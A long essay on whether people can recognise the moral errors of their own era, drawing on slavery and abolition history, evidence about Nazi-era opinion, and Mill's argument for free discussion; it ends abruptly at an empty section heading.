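# Can people recognise the moral errors of their own time? The historical record from slavery to the present

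## What it means to recognise a moral error while most people share it

Some of the practices that later generations condemn most strongly were widely accepted in their own day. Most people with a public voice supported, or at least acquiesced in, slavery, compulsory eugenic sterilisation, the persecution of Jews in Nazi Germany and racial segregation in the United States. Philosophers, historians and social psychologists have asked whether people living at such a time can recognise the moral error, which means judging a practice gravely wrong without hindsight and while most people around them still accept it.

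On one view, most people routinely fail to see the evil of their own day. In *What You Can't Say*, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2004) argued that his readers would probably have believed whatever they were supposed to believe if they had grown up among plantation owners before the American Civil War or in Germany in the 1930s. He described moral fashions as invisible to most of the people who follow them.

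The other view is that people can recognise moral errors through open discussion. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for it in 1859. The forum essay *What does moral progress consist of* argues that the main moral progress the world now needs is the defence of reason and liberalism, as a foundation for dealing with everything else. EricHerboso, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *EricHerboso's Shortform*, expects that open debate would eventually eliminate racist ideas if people were honestly trying to be rational. That is a demanding condition, and the post also describes how exhausting such debates are for the people whose treatment is being debated.

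Both views could be true, since a majority might fail to see a wrong for a century while argument slowly changes its mind. Graham thinks people are mostly conformists, but he also thinks that talking about an idea leads to more ideas, so he recommends discussing ideas with a few trusted friends and staying silent with everyone else. The views differ on how far anyone can rely on discussion to expose a wrong, and on how long its victims have to wait.

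### Four questions

"Could people at the time have seen it?" combines several questions. The first is whether anybody saw the wrong, and one clear objector is enough to show that somebody did. The second is whether the victims saw it, which is often easier to answer. The third is whether a majority saw it. The fourth is whether a person who heard both the objectors and everyone else had any reliable way to tell whom to believe.

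*Moral Luck and Dilemmas of Judgment*, a classroom reading from the educational organisation Facing History and Ourselves, covers all four in about two pages. It quotes the philosopher Peter Levine, who supposes that if he had been a non-Jewish German born in 1910, he would probably have been a Nazi supporter by 1939 "because most were". He also supposes that he would have been passionately against slavery if he had been born a slave in Virginia in 1850, but for it if he had been the son of a white slaveholder. So Levine thinks that the majority failed and that the victims did not. The reading then cites abolitionists and people who resisted Nazism as proof that individuals could recognise these evils, and reports that some conclude slaveholders and Nazi perpetrators should have known better.

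That last step needs more support. The abolitionists prove that some people saw the wrong and that the arguments against it were in circulation. But a slaveholder's son in the 1850s heard abolitionists alongside clergymen, politicians and reformers with quite different causes, many of them just as certain. To show that he could reliably tell who was right, one would have to explain what should have made him believe the abolitionists in particular. Levine does not claim to have such a method himself, and suspects he has "all kinds of blinders that I do not recognize."

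The case of the victims also shows that "most people" is ambiguous. It can mean most people in a society or most of those with a public voice, and under slavery these could be very different groups. A view may appear to be a consensus only because nobody counted the people who disagreed.

### Kinds of error

A moral error is a mistake about what matters or who counts, rather than about the facts. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, illustrates the difference between moral and factual errors with two antisemites who both advocate genocide. One believes that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and the other believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. Williams does not think either is much guiltier than the other, and that seems right. But the difference matters much more to whether people can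 recognise the error, because evidence can refute a conspiracy theory in a way that it cannot refute a view about just punishment.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the apparent moral error in the historical record is really factual error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), some hold that people largely share their fundamental principles and disagree about the non-moral facts. Others think some disagreements are about the fundamental principles themselves, or blame the distorting effect of emotions and interests. If the first group is right, better information would have prevented much of the harm, but if it is wrong, even a well-informed society can do terrible things. In practice, factual and moral error overlap. A planter who believes that enslaved people could not manage freedom holds a factual belief, but his income gives him a strong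 reason not to examine it.

People can also make the opposite mistake, a false alarm, in which they confidently judge that something is a grave evil or that some reform is a moral duty, and later generations reject the judgement. Williams points out that on most moral questions horrible mistakes are possible in more than one direction. For instance, a society can punish criminals too harshly or too leniently. This is easy to forget when the examples are slavery and the Holocaust, where the error was to accept too much. A person who denounced every practice of the age would miss no evils but would be useless as a guide, so any test of moral judgement has to count false alarms as well as overlooked evils.

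Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which many people privately doubt a norm but each wrongly believes that most others accept it. The psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the idea a century ago, and Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, quotes an early formula for it: "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes". The term applies only when the mistake is common to the group, and members are typically confident in their mistaken belief.

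Going along with a practice is poor evidence of approving it. Some people do approve, but others object and keep quiet because they are afraid or think they are alone, and others voice their disapproval but do nothing more. *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust* recounts polls from the Nazi era in which Americans widely disapproved of the treatment of Jews in Germany but were unwilling to help refugees. Many other people don't think about the matter. *Understanding the Third Reich and Other Great Evils*, a review essay in First Things that discusses the historian Ian Kershaw, repeats the remark that ordinary Germans "had many more things on their minds", and adds that everybody necessarily does, because of families, jobs and illness. Argument might change the minds of people who approve, but it does little for those who already object and are afraid to act, and it doesn't reach those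 who aren't paying attention.

### The realist assumption

Calling a past view an error, and not just a view that fell out of favour, assumes that there was something for it to be wrong about. That assumption is a form of moral realism, the position that some moral claims are true whatever a society believes. (The minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is weaker: moral claims purport to report facts, and some of them are true.) Williams states openly that he is assuming realism. A moral relativist would not. *Moral Relativism* (2004), in the same encyclopedia, defines relativism as the view that the truth or justification of a moral judgement is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. On that view, slavery could be permissible by American standards before the Civil War and impermissible by later ones, without anyone having discovered that it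 was wrong all along. Relativists can still allow for some error. Americans were already arguing against slavery before the war, and those who changed their minds may simply have accepted what their existing values implied. On this account, the slaveholder misread his own society's code. The reply works less well where the code's fundamental standards were themselves bad, and a dissident who attacked those standards would seem to be wrong by definition. Some relativists answer that the authoritative standards are the ones reasonable and well-informed members would accept, but then it is hard to explain why only members should have a say. Anyone who holds that a lone objector was right, and the whole society wrong down to its first principles, needs to assume something close to realism.

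### Evidence about past opinion

Levine's "most were" is an inference. Schrafstetter and Steinweis note in *The German People and the Holocaust* that Germany had no scientific opinion surveys in 1938. Nearly every other society whose moral errors people now discuss also lacked them, so historians have only a few imperfect substitutes.

Modern opinion polling began in the United States in the mid-1930s. In *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, Berinsky, Powell and colleagues (2011) count over 400 national surveys between 1936 and 1945, some with questions on lynching, the poll tax and beliefs about race. But the samples did not represent the population. Pollsters filled quotas instead of sampling at random, and George Gallup, whose main aim was to predict elections, set his quotas by each group's usual share of the vote. His December 1940 sample was 33 per cent female, 3 per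 cent African American and 12 per cent Southern, compared with 50, 9 and 25 per cent in that year's census. Interviewers could mostly choose whom to approach, and they preferred safe districts and approachable people, so almost 30 per cent of a typical Gallup sample had been to college, compared with 11 per cent of the population.

Reweighting the answers to match the census corrects some of the bias. Berinsky and colleagues found that it raised the share of Democrats by about four points on average but barely changed support for the military draft, because the effects of having too few Southerners and too few women cancelled out. Trends over time were almost the same with or without reweighting. But reweighting can only multiply the answers that interviewers collected, and on questions of race, Gallup most severely undercounted the group with the most at stake.

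The nearest equivalent for nineteenth-century Britain is the petition to Parliament. Every British subject had the right to petition, including the large majority who could not vote. In 1871 a quarter of a million women signed a single petition, five miles long, against laws that authorised invasive inspections of suspected prostitutes. Huzzey and Miller (2020) argue in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture* that the openness of petitioning makes petitions valuable. But most of the signature lists have not survived, so it is hard to check who signed, and middle-class campaigns had more resources for gathering names. *A Nation of Petitioners* (Cambridge University Press, 2024) stresses that campaigners also used petitions to recruit supporters and publicise a cause, whatever Parliament did with them. History Workshop's *Petition, Petition, Petition* observes that organised petitioners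 included conservatives and reactionaries as well as reformers.

A petition measures mobilisation at least as much as opinion. Huzzey and Miller's data for 1880 contain 1.5 million signatures on more than 250 issues, and over 580,000 people petitioned against Sunday licences for alcohol. This does not establish that Sunday drinking troubled the British more than any other issue that year. The views of people who did not sign are even harder to infer, since they may have disagreed, not cared, or never met a canvasser.

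Votes are officially counted, but they are an imperfect measure of what most people believed. In the early twentieth century the British franchise was still among the narrowest in Europe, and many candidates won their seats unopposed. A vote is also for a party's whole programme, so it doesn't show what the voter thought of each part. In July 1932, fourteen million Germans voted for the Nazi party, which had been openly antisemitic since 1919. According to Schrafstetter and Steinweis's summary of a chapter by the historian Richard Levy, not all of those voters were antisemites, but they were unwilling to defend the rights of Jewish citizens.

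Diaries come closer to what a person thought, but they can have gaps where historians most need evidence. Lore Walb, a nineteen-year-old admirer of the Nazis in the town of Alzey, wrote an entry on 6 November 1938 and no more that year. The nationwide pogrom known as Kristallnacht took place a few days later. When she published the diary in 1997, Walb explained that she had known what happened and had sensed a great crime, but could not take it in without losing her whole orientation. A historian with only the diary might have concluded that she had not noticed. Diarists are also few and unrepresentative of the wider population.

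Dictatorships leave another kind of record, because they want to know what people are saying. After the same pogrom, the head of the Gestapo, the secret police, in Bielefeld sent local offices fourteen sets of questions, the last about the public's response. The mayor of the rural district of Borgentreich replied that at least 60 per cent of the local population felt sorry for the Jews or did not understand the operation. Schrafstetter and Steinweis give several reasons to treat his answer with caution. The mayor may have been guessing. He may have played down the criticism to avoid looking as if he had failed to inspire enthusiasm for Nazism, or exaggerated it because he thought the pogrom foolish. The Gestapo was also asking for the names and addresses of critics, which gave people good reason to be careful about what they said.

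People can be deeply dissatisfied with a regime without objecting to the worst thing it is doing, so even a frank report of their discontent can be misleading about their moral views. *Contradictions in the mood of the 'little man'* (Peukert, 1989) describes secret Nazi Party and police reports that recorded very deep dissatisfaction behind the public show of unity. Much of it was about the economy.

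### Hindsight and the dissenters people remember

A German reading the newspaper in November 1938 did not know what would happen at Auschwitz, and did not have the word "genocide", which first appeared in print in 1944. Knowing the outcome makes the early signs look plainer than they were and the doubts of the time look like excuses. Correcting for hindsight is difficult because some of those doubts were excuses.

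People also judge the past by the values they hold now, so the recent past will usually look better than the distant past. This would happen even if values had drifted at random, because present values would still tend to be closer to recent values than to those of long ago. The appearance of steady improvement is therefore weak evidence that anyone was getting better at finding moral errors.

We also remember dissenters selectively. Graham, taking Galileo as his model, advises readers to collect the opinions that get people into trouble and ask whether each might be true. He asks, "Do we have no Galileos?" and thinks it unlikely that we have none. He is probably right that some opinions punished today will look sound in a century, but this doesn't help anyone identify them now. Suppose a hundred people each denounce a different common practice as a grave evil, and later generations come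 to agree with five of them. History books will record those five, and their readers will conclude that lone objectors tend to be right, even though a contemporary who followed one of the hundred at random would have had a 95% chance of being wrong.

The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Early campaigners for eugenics and for the prohibition of alcohol also believed they understood moral questions better than the public did, and few people now cite them as examples of moral courage. To work out how often a confident minority is right, a historian would have to find the forgotten objectors, and few biographers have looked for them.

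## Slavery: early objectors and the long delay before abolition

People objected to slavery long before anyone campaigned to end it. The oldest recorded objections date from ancient Greece, and the first mass movement against slavery began in Britain in 1787. One religious community in Pennsylvania heard a full case against slaveholding in 1688 but did not forbid it until 1776. Its minutes survive, so historians can follow the delay almost year by year.

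### Objections in antiquity

One of the earliest reports of an argument against slavery comes from Aristotle, who defended slavery. In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, he recorded the view that a master's rule over slaves is contrary to nature. Those who held this view argued that only law made one person a slave and another free, and that slavery was therefore unjust. Aristotle did not name them, and hardly anything they wrote has survived.

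Aristotle replied that some people are slaves by nature. A natural slave can follow reasoning but has none of his own, and so does better under a master, as a tame animal does better under human rule. This is largely a factual claim about people's minds, and Aristotle admitted that it was hard to apply. He wrote that nature would like to give slaves and freemen different bodies but often fails, and that a soul is harder to see than a body. He also granted that the objectors were right about some slaves. Victors in war customarily owned their captives, but the war might have been unjust, and a captive might not deserve slavery. Aristotle's theory therefore did not justify enslaving anyone who could reason for himself, but he did not ask how many of the slaves around him could.

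Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in Asia Minor, made one of the fiercest ancient attacks on slavery in a sermon from about AD 380, part of *In Ecclesiasten Homiliae*. He took up a biblical verse whose speaker boasts of acquiring slaves, and asked him, in Andrew Maguire's translation, "For how many obols [small coins] did you value the image of God?" *Mirrors of Death, Images of God* (Breedlove and Fogleman, 2024) identifies three premises in his argument: all human beings share one nature, that nature is free, and God gave humans authority over animals but not over one another. Gregory also mocked the contracts used to buy slaves, asking what would prove that one man owned another if moths ate the document. He argued that master and slave breathed the same air, fell ill in the same ways and turned to the same dust.

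Scholars disagree about what Gregory of Nyssa wanted his listeners to do. Huffmaster (2019), in *Slavery as a Foil*, points out that Gregory neither called for abolition nor told slaveholders to free their slaves at once, and argues that he was using slavery to illustrate human pride and the authority of God. Breedlove and Fogleman think that readings centred on pride underplay how much he said about freedom. Either way, he was nearly alone in criticising slavery. His brother Basil, also a bishop, owned slaves and held that slavery was good for them. Augustine, who worked from the same scriptures as the two brothers, taught that God imposed slavery as a just punishment for sin.

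Aristotle's opponents and Gregory both argued against slavery. Bradley's *The Bitter Chain of Slavery* says that nobody in Greek or Roman antiquity ever seriously questioned it, which is too strong if it includes arguments. But no ancient plan to abolish slavery survives, and no ancient movement tried to end it.

What slaves in ancient Greece thought is mostly lost. Forsdyke's *Slaves and Slavery in Ancient Greece* opens with a rare exception, a letter on lead from Lesis, who was almost certainly a slave. He told his mother that he was dying from whippings in a foundry, and begged her to get his masters to find him a better place. He did not ask for freedom, but a man in his position would probably ask only for what he had some chance of getting. Beyond this letter, Forsdyke cites little more than some questions that slaves put to the oracle at Dodona and a shepherd's graffito.

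Roman slaves left no extended accounts of their lives. Bradley has to rely on stories that circulated among owners, in which slaves steal, run away or obey orders too literally out of malice. One master ordered his slaves to speak only to answer questions. He then held up a banquet all evening for a guest who had already declined, because he had not asked the slave who carried the invitation for the reply. Such stories suggest that many slaves resented their own slavery, but they don't show whether many thought that nobody should be a slave. In Petronius's novel the *Satyricon*, the former slave Trimalchio has grown rich and keeps a huge household of slaves himself.

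### The Quakers, 1688 to 1776

The Quakers, or Society of Friends, are a Protestant group founded in England in the mid-seventeenth century. They had no formal ministers, and anyone could speak at their meetings. Local monthly meetings passed difficult business up to quarterly meetings and finally to a yearly meeting, which made the rules. It is hard to think of a setting in that period more favourable to a moral argument, but many Quakers in the American colonies owned slaves. In 1671 the founder, George Fox, advised slaveholding Friends in Barbados to treat their slaves mildly and free them after a term of years, perhaps thirty, according to Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *A Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony*, an 1843 history that quotes the old minutes.

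In April 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, went much further in a written protest against slavery. The transcript in the National Park Service's *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* contains most of the arguments that abolitionists were still using a century later. The Quakers argued that we should treat others as we want to be treated, whatever their colour. They said that many of the Africans had been stolen, that buying stolen goods is as bad as stealing, and that owners who sold husbands away from wives were forcing them into adultery. They asked whether slaves who rebelled would not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their masters had to keep them enslaved. They also worried that reports of slavery were giving Pennsylvania a bad name in Europe and putting off immigrants. They asked anyone who thought Christians were free to do such things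 to explain why.

The Quakers' monthly meeting found the protest against slavery too weighty to deal with and sent it to the quarterly meeting, which also found it too weighty. The Yearly Meeting declined to give a judgement because the question affected so many other places. Haverford College's *Manumitted* (2021) reports that many of the protesters left the Quakers in disappointment. In 1843 the Yearly Meeting's historians feared that the written protest no longer existed, but it turned up the following year. According to Mueller's *Early Protests*, it then went missing again until 2005. Other early protests may have been lost permanently.

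For the next half-century the Yearly Meeting dealt mainly with the slave trade and left slave ownership alone. In 1696 it advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves. Quakers in Chester, south of Philadelphia, asked for stronger measures in 1711, 1715, 1716 and 1729. In response to the second request, the Yearly Meeting told members to stop importing slaves, but also to "forbear judging or reflecting on one another", in public or in private, for keeping them. For a time, this discouraged criticism of slaveholders within an organisation that depended on open discussion. In 1716 it asked Friends to avoid buying newly imported slaves where they could, out of consideration for those who objected, and added that "this is only caution and not censure". It did not begin asking local meetings regularly whether members were complying until 1743.

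Benjamin Lay, an English Quaker, turned against slavery after a stay in Barbados. Friends Journal's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay* describes how he came to the Yearly Meeting of 1738 with a military uniform and a sword under his coat, carrying a hollow book that hid a bladder of red juice. He told the gathering that slave-keeping was the greatest sin in the world and stabbed the book, spattering the people nearby. The minutes for that year record that several members were satisfied that Friends were giving so little cause for complaint over slave imports. The Meeting also formally disowned Lay on the ground that he had never truly been a Friend, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Benjamin Lay*.

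Lay was right about slavery, but he was also a strict vegetarian who condemned alcohol, tobacco, tea and capital punishment. The historian Alec Ryrie, in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015), suspects that Lay's neighbours laughed. They could not have told from his manner which of his denunciations later generations would accept.

John Woolman's quieter approach was more successful. In 1742 his employer sold a woman and asked him to write the bill of sale. Woolman felt uneasy but wrote it, then told both the seller and the buyer that he believed slave-keeping was inconsistent with Christianity. His unease is a good example of what philosophers call moral perception, noticing that a situation involves a wrong rather than reasoning one's way to that conclusion. He later set out his reasoning in an essay, which he drafted in 1746 and published eight years later, according to Kaharas's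 *1754*. It reached more readers than any earlier Quaker essay against slavery. When Woolman stayed with slaveholding Quakers, he paid their slaves for any services, which, according to Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers*, embarrassed his hosts.

In 1754 the Yearly Meeting sent its members an epistle, probably by the teacher Anthony Benezet, that condemned buying slaves and asked owners to examine their reasons for keeping them. Four years later, the meeting, which saw war on the frontier as a divine judgement, declared that the Golden Rule should lead Friends to free their slaves. It sent Woolman and three others to visit slaveholders at home. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) calls this decision a turning point in the moral history of the Western world. The penalties were still mild. Members who imported, bought or sold slaves lost their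 say in the society's business but kept their membership, and those who only kept the slaves they already had faced no penalty under that rule.

The Yearly Meeting tightened the rules in 1774 but did not prohibit slaveholding until 1776. Haverford College dates the first expulsions to 1778. The rule did not free everyone Quakers had enslaved. Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* says that as opinion turned against slavery, many Quakers had sold the people they held, and few had freed them.

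The Germantown protesters relied on the Golden Rule in 1688, and the Yearly Meeting did the same in 1754 and 1758, so the delay was not for lack of a better argument. Part of it was procedural. The meeting wanted general agreement before it acted, which gave slaveholders something close to a veto, and it kept deferring to Friends in other provinces. The other part was money, as the epistle of 1754 plainly stated. Discussion eventually worked, but only because some members raised the matter again each time the meeting put it off, and others went from house to house. By then, almost everyone whom Quakers had held as slaves in 1688 must have died.

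### The British campaign, 1787 to 1833

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. They left slavery itself for later because the trade looked easier to end. Pamphlets, poems, sermons and pictures about the trade and the plantations then spread quickly through the country (HistPhil, 2023).

Much of this material was simply information. Most Britons had never seen a slave ship or a plantation. In 1783 a lawsuit revealed that the crew of the slave ship *Zong* had thrown 131 captives overboard in the hope of an insurance payment, and the first petition to Parliament followed that year. In 1788 and 1789 campaigners printed a plan of another ship, the *Brookes* of Liverpool, with more than 400 captives drawn to scale, side by side on its decks. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his autobiography in 1789. It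 was one of the first accounts of slavery by a former slave, and Seattle Pacific University (2015) counts it among the texts that influenced the abolition of the trade.

Campaigners also asked people to give up sugar from the slave plantations. "If we purchase the commodity, we participate in the crime," William Fox wrote in one pamphlet. He calculated that a family that used five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. The arithmetic was rough, but it gave households a way to think of a distant trade as something they were paying for.

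Petitions grew with each campaign, and no earlier British cause had organised on anything like this scale. By historians' usual counts, Parliament received about 100 petitions against the slave trade in 1788 and 519 in 1792, the latter with roughly 400,000 signatures. Ryrie gives a far higher figure of 1.5 million signatures for 1787 to 1791. If the population was about twelve million, as Ryrie says, even 400,000 signatures would be about one for every thirty people, including children. In 1833, campaigners sent in more than 5,000 petitions against slavery itself, with about 1.3 million signatures.

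Parliament did not ban the slave trade until 1807. In 1792 the House of Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end it gradually, but the House of Lords blocked the measure. Alarm at the French Revolution and news of the slave uprising in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, then set the campaign back. Many abolitionists expected slavery to die out without new captives, and a new antislavery society formed in 1823 still had only "Mitigation and Gradual Abolition" in its name.

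Enslaved people were less willing to wait. In 1823 they staged a largely peaceful rising in Demerara, in South America. In the winter of 1831 some 60,000 people in Jamaica joined a strike led by Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon. Sharpe told a missionary that he had learnt from the Bible that white people had no more right to enslave black people than the reverse. He clearly objected to slavery on principle, whereas Lesis's letter leaves it unclear whether Lesis opposed slavery in general. The authorities executed Sharpe in May 1832. In 1833 Parliament passed the Act abolishing slavery, which compensated the owners and made the people it freed work unpaid for a period as "apprentices".

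### The case for slavery

Some defenders of slavery were protecting their incomes, but the arguments for it are worth examining because people at the time had to weigh them against those of the abolitionists.

Several of the arguments for the slave trade rested on factual claims that evidence could test. Defenders said that the trade trained sailors for the navy, that many captives were prisoners of war who would otherwise have died, that the voyage was tolerable, and that France would take over the business if Britain gave it up. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson used the muster rolls of slave ships to show that their crews died at a terrible rate, and the plan of the slave ship *Brookes* made it hard to believe that the voyage was tolerable. The prediction about France was more reasonable, and Britain later spent decades using its navy and diplomacy to suppress other countries' slave trades.

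The claim that Africans were unfit for freedom was also empirical, at least on its face. William Knox, a slaveholder who wanted to convert slaves to Christianity, wrote of the "indolent stupidity" of new arrivals from Africa, who had just survived kidnapping and the Atlantic crossing. Ryrie observes that Europeans were slow to suspect that slavery had caused what they saw. Even then, some decided that freeing people so badly damaged by slavery would be irresponsible, so new evidence did not necessarily change the conclusion.

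Religious defences of slavery depended more on what people thought mattered most. Jacobus Capitein, born in Africa and enslaved as a child, became a minister in the Dutch Reformed Church and in 1742 published a popular book defending slavery. He argued that Christian freedom was freedom of the soul. He also had a practical motive, because slaveholders who feared that baptism would lead to emancipation were keeping missionaries away from their slaves. Accepting slavery so that missionaries could reach slaves was rational for someone who believed that salvation mattered infinitely more than liberty.

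In the American South before the Civil War, clergymen defended slavery by pointing out that in the Bible Abraham owned slaves, St Paul sent a runaway home, and Jesus never condemned the institution. They described an ideal of mutual duty between master and slave, which they thought kinder than a free labour market, and blamed abolitionist agitation for the failure to live up to it. Critics could easily show how far real plantations were from that ideal, but the scriptural argument was harder to answer. Ryrie concedes that in debating terms the proslavery side had the upper hand. Some abolitionists stopped looking for biblical passages to support them and said they simply knew that slavery was wrong.

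### What changed people's minds

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses this history to argue that moral argument alone rarely moves people who benefit from an injustice, because power and self-interest bias their judgement. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises a lecture that she begins with John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral qualms. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it.

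In Anderson's view, testimony, protest and experience changed people's views of slavery where argument could not. Testimony from former slaves contradicted the belief that Africans could not reason or feel as Europeans did. Mass petitions forced politicians to treat the issue as more than the concern of a few eccentrics, and resistance on the plantations made it hard to claim that slaves were content. After emancipation, free labour tested the planters' prediction that nobody would work without the whip.

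The British evidence supports the first part of this account better than the rest. Most slaveholders never changed their minds; Parliament outvoted them and then compensated them. Exceptions included Count Ernst Schimmelmann, the Danish finance minister, who owned slaves but got Denmark to outlaw its slave trade in 1792. His law allowed ten more years of trading, however, and Danish planters used them to import record numbers of people. The Quakers are a stronger exception, because Philadelphia's Quaker slaveholders faced no mass petition or uprising. Persuasion and the threat of expulsion were enough to end slaveholding among them, although this took most of a century.

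The people who did change their minds in large numbers were Britons who owned no slaves. Ryrie notes that relatively few people profited from the trade, and most of the public, like most members of Parliament, had nothing at stake beyond cheap sugar and tobacco. Argument and information persuaded them quickly. The 519 petitions of 1792 came only five years after the committee's first meeting. So Anderson's pessimism about argument seems right for people who profit from a wrong, but too strong for bystanders.

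Resistance by the enslaved had mixed effects on British opinion. The rising in Saint-Domingue produced atrocity stories that made abolitionists look naive. The later risings in Demerara and Jamaica helped the cause, but partly because the British public was angry about the treatment of white missionaries. The missionary John Smith died in prison after the Demerara rising, and according to Ryrie his death caused far more outrage in Britain than the killing of 250 slaves. After the Jamaican rising, the public was again most indignant about attacks on missionaries.

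Free labour in the West Indies came too late to explain the Act of 1833, though it could have affected later support for abolition. Its results were also open to dispute. Jamaica's sugar output fell sharply after emancipation, as many freed people chose to farm for themselves. Critics took this as proof that the planters had been right, while a sympathetic observer could reply that the people who had left to farm were working hard.

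Ryrie calls abolitionism "unmistakably a religious movement first and last", and the campaigners' language supports this. But Protestants had tolerated slavery for generations, and the Protestant Dutch kept it until 1863 with hardly any protest, so religion alone doesn't explain the timing. Ryrie attributes it to Britain's defeat in the American war, which led believers to ask what national sin God was punishing and weakened the slaveholding lobby by removing the American colonies. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, also traces the movement to the political and moral climate that followed the American Revolution. This is compatible with Anderson's main point, since the Germantown argument had been available for a hundred years before a military defeat made large numbers of people receptive to it.

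The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer profitable, but the slave trade was still large and lucrative when Parliament banned it. A better economic explanation is that industrial growth strengthened groups whose money did not come from the plantations, and who could oppose slavery without losing income. Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, similarly argues that changes in social, economic and epistemic conditions drive moral progress more than individuals' new insights do. Such changes help explain why so many people were free to join the campaign, but not why they chose slavery as their cause when there was plenty of misery in the mills at home.

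These causes are hard to separate because there is only one case to study. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Brown points out that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, but lasting and successful moral advocacy against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. The podcast's hosts see this as a strong clue that abolition was not inevitable. It is some evidence, but weaker than they suggest, because Britain then pressed other countries to follow, so nobody can know whether they would have produced their own movements.

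Self-interest and distance kept different groups from recognising that slavery was wrong. Planters and slave-ship crews saw the suffering every day, but they made their living from slavery. The Quaker epistle of 1754 had also warned that "a familiarity with evil" tends to bias the judgement. British sugar-buyers had much less to lose, but until the late 1780s most of them had seen and heard very little of the suffering. The abolition committee succeeded mainly by bringing them the evidence. Enslaved people did not need this evidence, but they had no vote, and before Equiano's generation hardly any of them had been able to address the British public.

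## Mill's argument of 1859 that errors are corrected by free discussion

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill published *On Liberty* in 1859, about 25 years after Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies. Its second chapter is the classic argument for letting people discuss every opinion, including those that almost everyone finds immoral. Mill did not trust majorities, and he thought that even most of the eminent men of every past generation had approved of things that nobody in his own time would justify. But he thought people could correct such mistakes through discussion and experience, as long as nobody stopped them from hearing the other side.

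### The harm in silencing an opinion

Mill argued that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true, partly true or false.

If a silenced opinion is true, the people who silence it lose the chance to find out that they were wrong. They are sure it is false, but people have often been sure of things that turned out to be mistaken. Mill said they assume infallibility, by which he meant that they decide the question for everyone else without letting others hear the opposing case. He did not object to their feeling sure, and someone who thinks an opinion wicked and argues against it in public does not assume infallibility.

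Mill's argument depends on his belief that people judge poorly but can correct their mistakes. He thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a question that is not self-evident, and that the hundredth is only somewhat better. Experience alone is not enough to correct them, because people have to interpret it and can misread it as badly as William Knox misread the captives he saw. Mill concluded that we may rely on a belief only if there is "a standing invitation to the whole world" to refute it. Evan Williams later called for a marketplace of ideas for a similar reason.

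Mill argued that censors cannot avoid the need for free discussion by calling an opinion harmful rather than false, as they often do. He said that whether an opinion is harmful is also open to dispute, and that people cannot settle the dispute fairly if only one side may speak. The Philadelphia Quakers' advice against judging slaveholders had the same flaw, because it discouraged criticism without settling whether slaveholding was right.

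Mill thought that most unpopular opinions are partly true. His example was Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked the artificiality of civilised life when educated Europeans were delighted with it. Mill thought that civilisation's admirers were closer to the truth than Rousseau, but that Rousseau had seen truths they overlooked. On the great political questions, he argued, the minority opinion should be encouraged as well as tolerated, because it usually represents interests that everyone else is neglecting. This rule is useful for finding errors about whose interests count, but it also encourages minorities who neglect the interests of others.

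Mill argued that even a false opinion is worth hearing, because people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it and eventually forget what it means. He pointed to Christians who sincerely say that the poor are blessed and that one should love one's neighbour as oneself, but who take their standards of conduct from the custom of their nation or class. This part of his argument fits the history of slavery well, because the Germantown protesters asked other Quakers to notice what followed from a rule they already professed.

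### Socrates, Jesus and Marcus Aurelius

Mill gave examples of decent people condemning someone whom later ages honoured. An Athenian court put Socrates to death for impiety and corrupting the young, and Mill saw every reason to think that the judges honestly believed him guilty. He thought the high priest who condemned Jesus for blasphemy was probably as sincere as any respectable Victorian, and that most of those who shuddered at the priest's conduct would have done the same if they had been born Jews at that time. Peter Levine similarly supposes that he himself would have supported the Nazis.

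Mill's most striking example was Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic philosopher who ruled the Roman Empire from 161 to 180. Mill thought that no ruler had ever had better grounds for considering himself the wisest and best man of his time, and that the emperor's writings hardly differed from the teachings of Christ. Yet Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians. He believed that reverence for the gods held a fragile society together, and he could see that Christianity aimed to end it. Since he also found its story of a crucified God incredible, he considered it his duty to suppress the religion. Mill argued that Christians who wanted to punish atheists had no argument that Marcus could not have used against Christians, and that anyone who still wanted to punish opinions would have to believe himself wiser and better than Marcus.

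Historians disagree about how much of the persecution Marcus himself directed. Mill's point requires only that an intelligent and conscientious ruler could have reasoned this way, which is easy to believe. Good character and a good education do not protect people from grave moral error, and a sense of duty can make the error worse.

Mill's own blind spots support the same conclusion. He credited Marcus Aurelius with "the most unblemished justice", although Marcus ruled one of the largest slave societies in history. He also held that the principle of liberty did not apply to peoples he called barbarians, and that despotism over them was legitimate if it improved them. Mill had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India. He took unusual care to answer his critics, but few of them were Indians living under Company rule.

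The Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse, a critic of liberal society, found another weakness in Mill's examples. In *Repressive Tolerance*, Marcuse (1965) pointed out that Mill picked his persecuted truths with hindsight and that some of them contradicted each other. Mill listed both the friar Savonarola and Fra Dolcino among the victims, though Savonarola would have burned Dolcino. Marcuse added that "heresy by itself, however, is no token of truth." Mill could accept this, because he was arguing only that censors cannot reliably tell the valuable heresies from the rest. But his examples do not show that a dissenter is likely to be right.

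### Why truth can lose

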